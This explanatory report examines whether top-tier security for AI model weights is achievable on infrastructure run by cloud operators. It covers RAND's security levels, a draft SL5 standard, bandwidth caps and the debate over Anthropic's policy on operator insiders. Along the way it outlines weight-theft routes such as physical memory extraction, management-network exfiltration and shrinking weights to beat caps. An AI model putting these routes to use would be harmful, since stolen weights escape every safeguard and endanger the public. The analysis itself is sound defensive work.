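# Whether high security for AI model weights is achievable on infrastructure run by others

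## Model weights, security levels and rented compute

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a full copy can run the model. Most frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, train and serve their models on computers that other companies own or run. The lab is a tenant, and the company that runs the data center or cluster is its operator. The security of the weights therefore depends partly on buildings, software and staff outside the lab's control. How well this arrangement can protect the weights against the world's best state hackers is an open question.

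### Why a copy matters

A language model converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, which are also numbers, in layer after layer, and converts the result back into text. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These weights take up terabytes on disk.

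*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organization RAND, makes the standard case for guarding model weights ahead of a lab's other secrets. It observes that the weights combine all the expensive parts of developing a model, including computing time, training data and improvements in method. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND then put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

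A theft also cannot be undone. A lab can refuse dangerous requests on its own service, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a model, but none of these controls work on a stolen copy. The copy loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps every capability it had when it was stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

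The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Research ideas are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to these ideas and found that they leak through conversations, documents and glimpsed screens, whereas a lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

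A lab can encrypt weights at rest, meaning on disk, and in transit, meaning on the network between machines, so that a thief who copies the file can't use it without the key. Protecting weights in use, while the model runs, is harder because the chip normally has to multiply the unencrypted values. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

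Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has become faster since. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that ran a small model, with eight billion weights, on a single Nvidia H100 accelerator (a chip specialized for AI computation). It processed a prompt of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, in about six minutes. This was 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, which needed 1,651.9 seconds. The same chip does that job in well under a second on unencrypted data. The system encrypts only the user's text, so the server can still read the weights.

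Any frontier model's weights must exist in readable form somewhere inside the machines that run it, so anyone with deep enough control of those machines can try to take the weights.

### The five security levels

RAND first defined five classes of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which describe single operations by their staff, time, money and existing access. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the attacker class of the same number.

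| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million |
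| SL5 | Top cyber-capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion |

RAND describes an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". These attackers include famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Insiders are included despite their small budgets because they start with access, and RAND's example is a senior member of the lab's research team. On rented infrastructure, a technician employed by the operator can have comparable access without the lab ever having interviewed them.

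An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". These attackers have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year.

An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". The attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker, as well as infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Even the most capable states run only a handful of operations like this. The same intelligence service may therefore pose an SL4 threat to one target and an SL5 threat to another, depending on how much it wants what the target has. Here, a top-tier state attacker means one of the top cyber-capable institutions pursuing a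 lab's weights as a top priority.

RAND worded its definition of SL5, the top security level, more cautiously than those of the lower levels. It expected systems at the lower levels to "likely" stop attacks, but for SL5 it asked only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop "most" of them. SL5 does not require perfect security, so it would be unfair to fail rented infrastructure for lacking it.

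RAND also distinguished each security level, which is an outcome, from its "benchmark", a list of recommended measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum needed to achieve that level. It based these estimates on interviews with 32 experts and a review of known attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Neither group can point to decisive evidence, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody outside a few governments can test a data center against a billion-dollar operation, so any statement that a site "meets SL5" is a judgment about its design.

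RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and warned that strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. The list includes suppliers of services and equipment as a separate route of attack, and an operator of rented compute is such a supplier, with unusually close access.

### What a lab rents

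"The cloud" covers several arrangements that leave the tenant with very different amounts of control. Three terms are needed to tell them apart. Firmware is software built into a chip or circuit board. It starts the hardware and runs beneath the operating system. A hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and keeps them separate. The control plane is the software an operator uses to create, move, configure and shut down machines.

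In the arrangement closest to ownership, the lab buys its own machines and leases space, power and cooling in someone else's building. The operator's guards and technicians can get near the hardware, but the lab chooses the equipment and runs all the software on it. In bare-metal rental, the operator also owns the machines and rents them out whole, without a hypervisor. The lab installs its own operating system, while the operator remains responsible for the hardware and usually for much of its firmware.

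Large clouds usually rent out virtual machines. The operator then also runs the hypervisor, the software beneath the lab's operating system, which can read the virtual machines' memory unless the hardware prevents it. The control plane matters as much as the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that even where an operator's staff cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine, someone can typically still duplicate it or change its security settings through an administrative interface.

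Finally, a cloud provider may serve the model to customers through its own interface, as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services do. A lab that distributes its model this way places the weights inside a service that another company operates, and by default the lab controls very little of the path the weights take from storage to the chip.

| Arrangement | Building and physical access | Machines | Hypervisor | Operating system and model-serving software |
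|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's machines in a leased building | Operator | Lab | Lab, if any | Lab |
| Bare-metal rental | Operator | Operator | None | Lab |
| Virtual machines | Operator | Operator | Operator | Lab |
| Cloud that serves the model | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Real contracts don't fit these categories neatly, and a lab may use several arrangements at once, perhaps training on a dedicated cluster while selling access through two or three clouds. The word "Lab" in the table also doesn't mean that the lab made the item. Even a lab that owned all its buildings and machines would still buy chips, and the firmware inside them, from outside manufacturers.

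Several technologies are designed to return some control to the tenant. A key management system (KMS) stores encryption keys and decides who may use them. Clouds offer one as a standard service, so the operator of the machines often runs the KMS too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's own operating system and administrators cannot read. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which hardware and code is running, which a remote party can check. With these, a lab can set the KMS to release the key to the weights only to a TEE whose attestation shows it is running approved code. This way of protecting data during processing is known as confidential computing, and RAND's benchmark calls for it from SL4 upward, when available. Its security depends on the hardware and its signing keys, which the lab must trust instead of the operator's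 administrators.

### Three questions inside one

People who argue about whether rented infrastructure can be highly secure are often arguing about different questions: whether anyone can reach SL5 on any premises, whether renting makes it harder, or whether renting makes it impossible.

The published view on whether anyone can reach SL5 has shifted in two years. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements on behalf of a cross-industry task force that wants frontier labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They found that current commercial accelerators still lack some of the necessary protections. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that purpose-built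 SL5 sites for running finished models "can be implemented today using proven technologies".

That conclusion applies only to a narrow kind of site, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommended such sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that trains new models every few months and serves a mass public needs nearly the opposite. The proposal is also still a design, and it calls for others to begin detailed engineering and prototyping. SL5 looks attainable for a finished model kept at such a site, but it still seems unproven for the way labs work now.

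Current practice is far below either. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that placed both labs at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarized the same report as placing both below that level. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. According to Faisal, however, Anthropic wrote in its own August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with novel chains of unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. Neither account ties the ratings to rented hardware in particular. The ratings do mean that no lab has yet built SL5 security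 on either rented or owned hardware, so any comparison of the two is still hypothetical.

Whether renting makes SL5 harder, and by how much, is best judged by comparing a lab that rents with the same lab on its own site, with the same money and staff. Renting adds the operator's employees and control plane, and often other customers on the same premises, as sources of risk. It can also bring expertise that a young company lacks. RAND said that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, but it was discussing SL1, where the attacker is an amateur with $1,000.

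The claim that SL5 is impossible on rented infrastructure needs much more support. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for every component and person whose failure or betrayal would by itself break the protection. Renting rules out SL5 only if it leaves something in that base that no contract, design or cryptography can remove or bring up to the standard. A lab on its own land must also trust its guards, builders and chip suppliers, and an operator could in principle vet its people as strictly as any lab, so having to trust the operator for something does not by itself rule out SL5. The answer may also differ between a leased hall full of the lab's own machines and a shared cloud that holds the weights.

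## What the highest security level requires of a data center

The most detailed public description of an SL5 site is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit effort began a year earlier, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and staff from companies that lease out data center space. The task force wants a lab to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to do so.

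Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. It consists of additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. It is written for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, so the lab's best models are worth more used internally than sold. An SL5 network therefore contains no machine that the public can reach. If a lab also sells access to the same model from ordinary servers, the weights on those servers lack SL5 protection, whether the lab rents or owns the servers.

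### A sealed network in a sealed building

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Several buildings, including a lab's offices, can share the network over links that pass through two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Inside this network, Weight Enclaves hold the machines that read the protected weights to train, run or study a model. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Data too large for an enclave's capped outbound link must travel on encrypted disks. These rules conflict with current practice. Microsoft, for example, joins data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*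 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

Machines in an enclave run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers cannot open interactive coding sessions there. Less restricted experiments, including those that the models write, run in confined machines elsewhere on the sealed network.

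The building follows ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out of the equipment, and the rules ban wireless devices, conference cameras and microphones. Racks in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielding, which must reduce the power of emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of the original.

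Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the hardened areas, called Red Zones, without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people, one of them SenL-5, must approve an operation on the weights. The vetting is modeled on a government background check but relies on sources that a private company can lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a top-tier state attacker.

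Finally, the accelerators must prevent the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing their secrets if opened. Current commercial chips don't meet all these requirements. Chip makers have to design such features in before manufacture, so a buyer must ask for them years ahead.

When a lab uses someone else's data center, it matters a great deal which of these measures the lab could check for itself. In the table, "from outside" means without the lab's own staff at the site.

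| Requirement | Can a contract impose it? | Can the lab verify it from outside? | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Yes | No. The lab can test its own machines' connections but cannot rule out an extra link | That no unlisted cable or management connection exists |
| Each Weight Enclave in one facility | Yes | Partly, if the lab controls the encryption keys and knows where it sent them | That nobody moves machines or copies storage to another site |
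| Hardware cap on outbound traffic | Yes | Partly, if the lab supplies and seals the device | The settings, if the operator runs the device, and the absence of a way around it |
| ICD 705 construction | Yes, before building starts | No. An inspector has to see the walls go up | That nobody alters the shell between inspections |
| Shielded racks | Yes | No. Someone has to measure the emissions on site | That staff keep the racks closed and unmodified |
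| Two-person access by SenL-5 staff | Yes, as far as employment law allows | No. The lab can only read the records it receives | The quality of the vetting and the truth of the entry logs |
| Signed code only | Yes | Largely, through attestation | Little, if the chips and their firmware are sound |
| Tamper-protected accelerators | Mainly through the chip maker | Partly, through attestation and tests on a sample | How staff handle the chips after delivery |

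A contract can impose nearly all of these requirements, but it offers little protection because it only entitles the lab to compensation after a breach, which doesn't recover stolen weights. Attestation provides the best remote evidence, but it covers only chips and code, so it cannot reveal a second cable or a technician who went in alone. For the remaining requirements, the lab needs the right to keep its own inspectors on site with access to the walls, the wiring and the door. An operator could grant that right, and a lab that rents without it would have to trust the operator to meet most of SL5's physical requirements.

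### Who has to own the site

The standard has no clause on ownership. Its requirements apply to "the organization", without making clear whether that means the lab, the operator or both. The contributors include people from OpenAI and Anthropic and the security chief of Fluidstack, a company that runs AI clusters for other firms, so the group probably did not assume that every lab would own its buildings.

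The air gap rules out a standard cloud account, because the operator runs the control plane from elsewhere, which requires an outside connection. Negotiating stricter terms for such an account would not be enough to reach SL5. An operator could instead install a separate control plane inside the air gap and staff it with people who meet the access rules.

Sharing a building may be acceptable. A facility may contain areas outside the Red Zones if they have no network path to the protected information, so another customer could apparently occupy them. But Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how far Red Zones must separate their power, cooling and fire suppression, and either decision could rule out sharing. If an enclave needs its own building, a hall that a lab shares with other customers cannot qualify.

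The standard's visitor rule allows vendors into a Red Zone only under continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, with a log of everything they do. If the lab is "the organization", the operator's technicians count as vendors, and lab employees have to escort them. At a large site this would be constant work, since Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. The alternative is to vet the operator's technicians to SenL-5. The standard does not forbid this and already assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers.

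A lab that runs its own data center also has machines that break and needs equally trusted people to fix them, but it employs those people itself. The standard reproduces NIST's notes on insider threats, which stress personnel records because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of disgruntlement often precede insider crimes. An outside operator holds those records for its own technicians, so a tenant would learn of trouble only if the operator chose to report it or the contract required it to.

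The standard calls for each main contractor to write the same security terms into its subcontracts, and for checks on suppliers' suppliers. For a tenant, the main contractor would be the data center's operator, which hires builders, guards and cooling engineers. Even if every subcontract includes the terms, the tenant has less evidence at each step that anyone follows them. A company that owns its data center also hires builders and cooling firms, but deals with them directly.

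Certification does not close the gap. Under ICD 705 a government authority approves a room, whereas version 0.1 gives that role to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. If the operator's manager approves the room, the lab, as tenant, must rely on the operator's own assurance, while approval by the lab's officer requires that the lab have enough access to inspect the room. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance, a doubt that also applies to a lab certifying its own building.

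### How a bandwidth cap works, and who controls it

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave a network. The standard calls for hardware that enforces one at the boundary of every Weight Enclave, so that theft stays slow even if an intruder gets past the other defenses unnoticed. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the link speed. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) to copy out at 10 gigabits a second, but 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit a second.

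| Outbound cap | Thief fills the whole link | Thief uses a tenth of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.5 years |

The attacker in RAND's definition of SL5 can spend several years on one operation, so 93 days is not long. The cap helps mainly by forcing the attacker to choose between speed and stealth. Filling the link for three months would crowd out the lab's own traffic, which someone should notice. Using only a tenth of the link to stay hidden would take two and a half years, and by then newer models may have overtaken the stolen one. The attacker can also round 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the 93 days to 23, with some loss of quality. The largest models, however, run to several terabytes and would take longer to copy. Version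 0.1 sets no figure for the cap and leaves each organization to choose one based on the size of its models and the threat it expects.

The bandwidth cap can't be lower than the lab's own needs. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text, enough for about 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. That would be enough for a research group but not for a mass-market chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or moving machines that need a lot of data into the enclave. They also say that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output, and that a lab for which this isn't true needs other controls.

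Weaker caps are already in use. Anthropic lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the safeguards for ASL-3, its own security tier designed against non-state attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that Anthropic enforces this cap at the network level, whereas even SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

A lab with its own site buys the limiter on outgoing traffic, installs it and decides who may open it. On a rented site, the outgoing fiber usually ends in the operator's equipment. If the operator also runs the limiter, one bribed network engineer may be able to raise the cap, and the same engineer may also maintain the systems whose traffic readings would expose the change. A lab can avoid this by placing its own limiter in its own locked room, ahead of the operator's first switch, and treating everything beyond that point as hostile. This seems workable where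 the lab leases a room for its own machines. It is much harder in a shared cloud, because the operator's network runs all the way to each server and there may be no single exit to guard.

Even a bandwidth limiter that the lab controls slows only the cable it sits on. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it uses a separate management network and works independently of the main operating system. If that network had an uncapped connection to the outside at 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte of data could leave in a little over two hours. A technician could also avoid the cap by carrying out a disk. The limiter is therefore worth installing on rented premises only if the lab can also be sure that the other network connections and the building's exits are secure.

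### Other standards in preparation

A tenant could more easily press an operator on security if an independent body certified sites against a recognized standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards, including NIST's general frameworks and ISO 27001, with the needs of AI training. It found many of their controls still sound but concluded that none of the standards was designed with AI training in mind. Some assume, for instance, that a defender can inspect traffic at points that do not exist in the networks between accelerators. Labs and operators therefore improvise their own controls and have no shared basis for assessing them. The study covered only sites with one tenant and one owner and left other ownership models for later work.

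NIST has begun to fill the gap with Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, which was open for public comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. The draft is narrower than the SL5 Standard. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, supply chain and staff to a companion effort, so it omits most of what a tenant finds hardest to check. It also describes a different kind of data center, with a gateway that takes in user requests and storage that exchanges data with outside systems. It presents a cap on traffic, which is central to the SL5 Standard, as an option for "some high-security AI data centers".

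The NIST draft is clearer than the SL5 Standard about the parties' separate interests. It describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centers. Model owners need to protect their weights, users need to protect their data, and operators need to protect their machines from malicious tenants. The operators' need complicates a lab's demands, because an operator that gives a tenant full control of a room and can't see what runs there gives up part of its own defense. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing and continuous checks on every user and device, but they don't specify what level of attacker these measures should withstand.

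RAND is also working on a standard for a lower level, SL3. At a NIST (2026) workshop on July 22 and 23, RAND's Jair Aguirre gave a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5. The agenda doesn't give the standard's requirements, but an operator could probably meet them much sooner than those for SL5. Meeting them would help protect a tenant against a rogue technician, but it would not justify a claim to be safe from a top-tier state attacker. The agenda listed no talk on SL4, the level between them.

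### How close labs are today

No lab is known to meet SL5. In *Security*, a conference talk on May 30, 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. She presented this as her own impression, since labs do not publish their level.

A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, according to the reports it cites, an unauthorized group used the company's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The group did not take the model's weights. The essay's estimate and Thiergart's both put the labs well short of SL5, but they are weak evidence of progress since 2025 because they come from people with different access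 to the facts.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, states that current best practice does not reach SL5. The task force thinks that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI can automate AI research, which is the moment the standard is meant for. According to the training program MATS, team members are now building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs and aim for 2028.

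Competition helps explain the delay. In the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that a lab bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to rivals if it alone pays for strong security. Anthropic has similarly argued that some of its former policy commitments make sense only if other companies match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which cites a commitment to a RAND security level as an example.

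Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He called for a national program over two to three years, in which the government would first build small pilot sites to run finished models, and then full-scale SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A lab would then reach SL5 on premises it did not own, but the owner would be a state with its own intelligence services rather than a commercial landlord.

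### Doubts that anyone can reach it

Some people with experience in formal security work think the goal is unachievable. In their view, if running machines must read a file, no defender can be 80 percent confident of keeping a determined state from stealing it for two years. States regularly steal classified information from one another, even from networks built for secrecy, and a commercial model needs many more copies, users and engineers than a secret document. They also doubt that companies would accept the necessary isolation. They say organizations that ask for maximum security often balk at what it requires and adopt something weaker under the same name.

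*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, holds that labs are at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5. RAND's benchmark suggests that a lab write critical software itself or get it only from an extremely reliable source. The essay points out that new in-house software has had few users to find its flaws, whereas popular public tools have had many. The same problem would arise if a lab left an experienced operator and replaced a heavily used platform with its own.

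The absolute view is difficult to test while no full SL5 site exists to attack. It is strongest for a model on sale to millions of people and weaker for a sealed site with a small staff, where data can leave only slowly and the defender has to protect the weights only until they lose their value. RAND's definition also does not specify how long a defense must hold.

If the skeptics are right, owning the building would not be enough to protect a lab's weights. Compared with renting, it would change only how much a theft costs and how long it takes. If they are wrong, an SL5 site needs someone with the authority to inspect every wall, cable and person inside it, which an owner has from the start but a tenant has to get from the operator.

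## The argument that a lab is only as secure as its compute provider

A tenant has to trust its operator's executives as well as the technicians who enter the machine rooms. In a November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that because of this dependence a lab can protect its weights no better than its compute provider does. He also argued that Anthropic was therefore breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Some of the replies address only the claim about Anthropic, which could be false even if the general claim is true.

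### How the argument works

The general claim has three premises:

1. Operators' machines hold the weights in readable form. Anthropic already offered Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and on the day of the post it announced that Microsoft would host the model too. Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sit in a large number of these companies' ordinary data centers. The machines there have to decrypt the weights, at least briefly, to run the model.
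2. A senior executive at an operator can give a team private access to one of those machines. The team might alter a few entries in the access log, or redirect the setup of a new server so that the weights load onto a different machine. Habryka doubted that Anthropic has access to the cameras or to tamper-proof entry records at these sites. Even if it does, he wrote, it could hardly confirm that the cameras cover every machine.
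3. A competent team with unlimited physical access can extract the weights. It could manipulate the hardware so that the machine writes its memory to a disk, or read the data as they travel between memory and processor.

If all three hold, the lab's defenses against outsiders make no difference to this attacker, and the lab's security cannot exceed the operator's.

The premise about where the weights are is well supported. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the services that offer its main commercial models. The evidence that physical access is enough to take the weights is less direct. The 2025 design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes the protections a lab would need against its operator, and Habryka observed that most of them are not standard practice in data centers. He guessed that a mildly sophisticated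 team could take the weights from a typical rack running Claude, but said that he was not very confident and had spent a few dozen hours thinking about the subject.

Even if a lab can be no more secure than its compute provider, a lab with an excellent provider could still be very secure. A lab that owns its data centers faces a similar limit, set by its own staff. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so each could have a use for a competitor's weights.

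### The charge that Anthropic broke its own policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Habryka wrote. It required models under the ASL-3 security standard to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and named corporate espionage teams among those attackers. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, including through compromised insiders. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit unknown software flaws.

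Habryka argued that a team stealing weights for an Amazon or Google executive is a corporate espionage team, so if Anthropic could not stop such a team, it was not meeting its standard. He did not think the exception for ten powerful groups applied, because an operator with physical access does not need to exploit unknown software flaws. He also argued that if companies like Amazon and Google counted as such groups, the list would be much longer than ten.

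The dispute then became about whether an operator's staff count as "insiders". If they do, Anthropic never promised to stop them, because a footnote in its policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the month in which it first activated ASL-3. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

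The wording of version 2.2 favors Habryka's view that the exclusion doesn't cover a compute provider's employees. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and the change log justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. Another clause requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment, which is hard to reconcile with exempting the people who run that environment. Habryka estimated that the broader definition covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100.

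He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and his complaint was that a company's published policy should match what the company does. He did not call Anthropic's choice of hosts especially reckless.

### The replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that partners must have equivalent controls, such as role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests and protections against insider threats.

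Controls of the kind Clinton described would make it harder for an executive to arrange secret access. But the operator runs those controls, and an executive who can order a theft may also be able to order an exception to them. Habryka therefore asked whether Anthropic was confident that no operator could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. That is a defense against the charge of breaking the policy, but it does not show that such a theft would fail.

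Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point about scope and defended it as a natural use of the word "insider". He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against for similar reasons whoever employs them, and the US government's guidance on insider threats seemed to support his reading. At the current level of AI capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he did not think theft by an operator added much to that risk.

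When Habryka pressed him, Karnofsky explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the footnote referred to systems. Habryka pointed out that the charge applies again under this narrower meaning. Most data center managers are not authorized to handle Claude's weights, so they would not be exempt, and the policy would promise protection against them. Karnofsky thought such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was not personally confident of that. He said he would advocate clearer wording in the next version.

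Karnofsky also doubted the motive. He did not believe that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve a theft while AI is no more capable than it was then. If he is right, an attempt is less likely, but the general claim still holds because it concerns only what an operator could do.

Another commenter challenged the premise about executives more directly, arguing that a well-built cloud gives no employee at any rank access to customers' data and that Amazon designed its Nitro servers on that principle. Habryka agreed that nobody can simply walk up to a server and take its contents. But he said that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that the equipment in today's data centers is not yet good enough to stop them.

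Dave Kasten had raised a different objection in an earlier discussion of the same problem. He accepted that operators do not usually offer "zero trust", an arrangement in which the tenant does not have to trust the operator at all, but he denied that this makes them insecure. Organizations routinely use compensating controls, such as supervision, locked areas and audits, to reduce risks they cannot remove. Kasten argued that the risk would be substantially lower if Anthropic could be highly confident that Amazon's own protections against insiders work and stay in place. He cited the classified clouds that operators run for the US government as a sign of what they can do. He also warned against relying on zero trust alone, because large operators employ former government hackers who used to attack such networks routinely.

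Habryka replied that the weights sit in ordinary data centers, which were not built to resist the executives in charge of them. He offered two-to-one odds that an independent expert would side with him, which shows his confidence but adds no evidence. Kasten was right that the absence of zero trust does not prove an operator is insecure. But his controls are weakest against the attacker Habryka described, because that attacker manages the people who operate them.

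### How much deterrence is worth

The entrepreneur Max Hodak made the fullest case for deterrence in a Twitter exchange with Habryka. He argued that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, and the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers is about zero. Habryka answered that executives under pressure do commit felonies, as they did in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

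He also sketched a case in which theft might be profitable. Suppose that 30 percent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value. If getting caught would destroy a share *L* of that value, the expected loss is 0.10 × *L*, so the theft has a positive expected return whenever *L* is below 30 percent.

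These inputs are hypothetical, and the calculation treats the company as one person who stands to gain or lose. In reality, shareholders would collect most of the gain, while the executive who gave the order would risk prison. This is probably the best reason to expect deterrence to work on a large public company.

Habryka thought an attempt unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft has a corporate espionage team capable of the job at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. At 6 percent every year, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be about 27 percent (1 − 0.94⁵). These are one person's guesses, and he expected the temptation to grow as models became more valuable.

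Deterrence cannot raise a site's security level, because RAND's levels describe which attacks a system can withstand once someone has decided to launch them. Relying on the operator's fear of prosecution may be a sensible business decision for a lab, but it does not bring the site closer to SL5.

### When the attacker is a state

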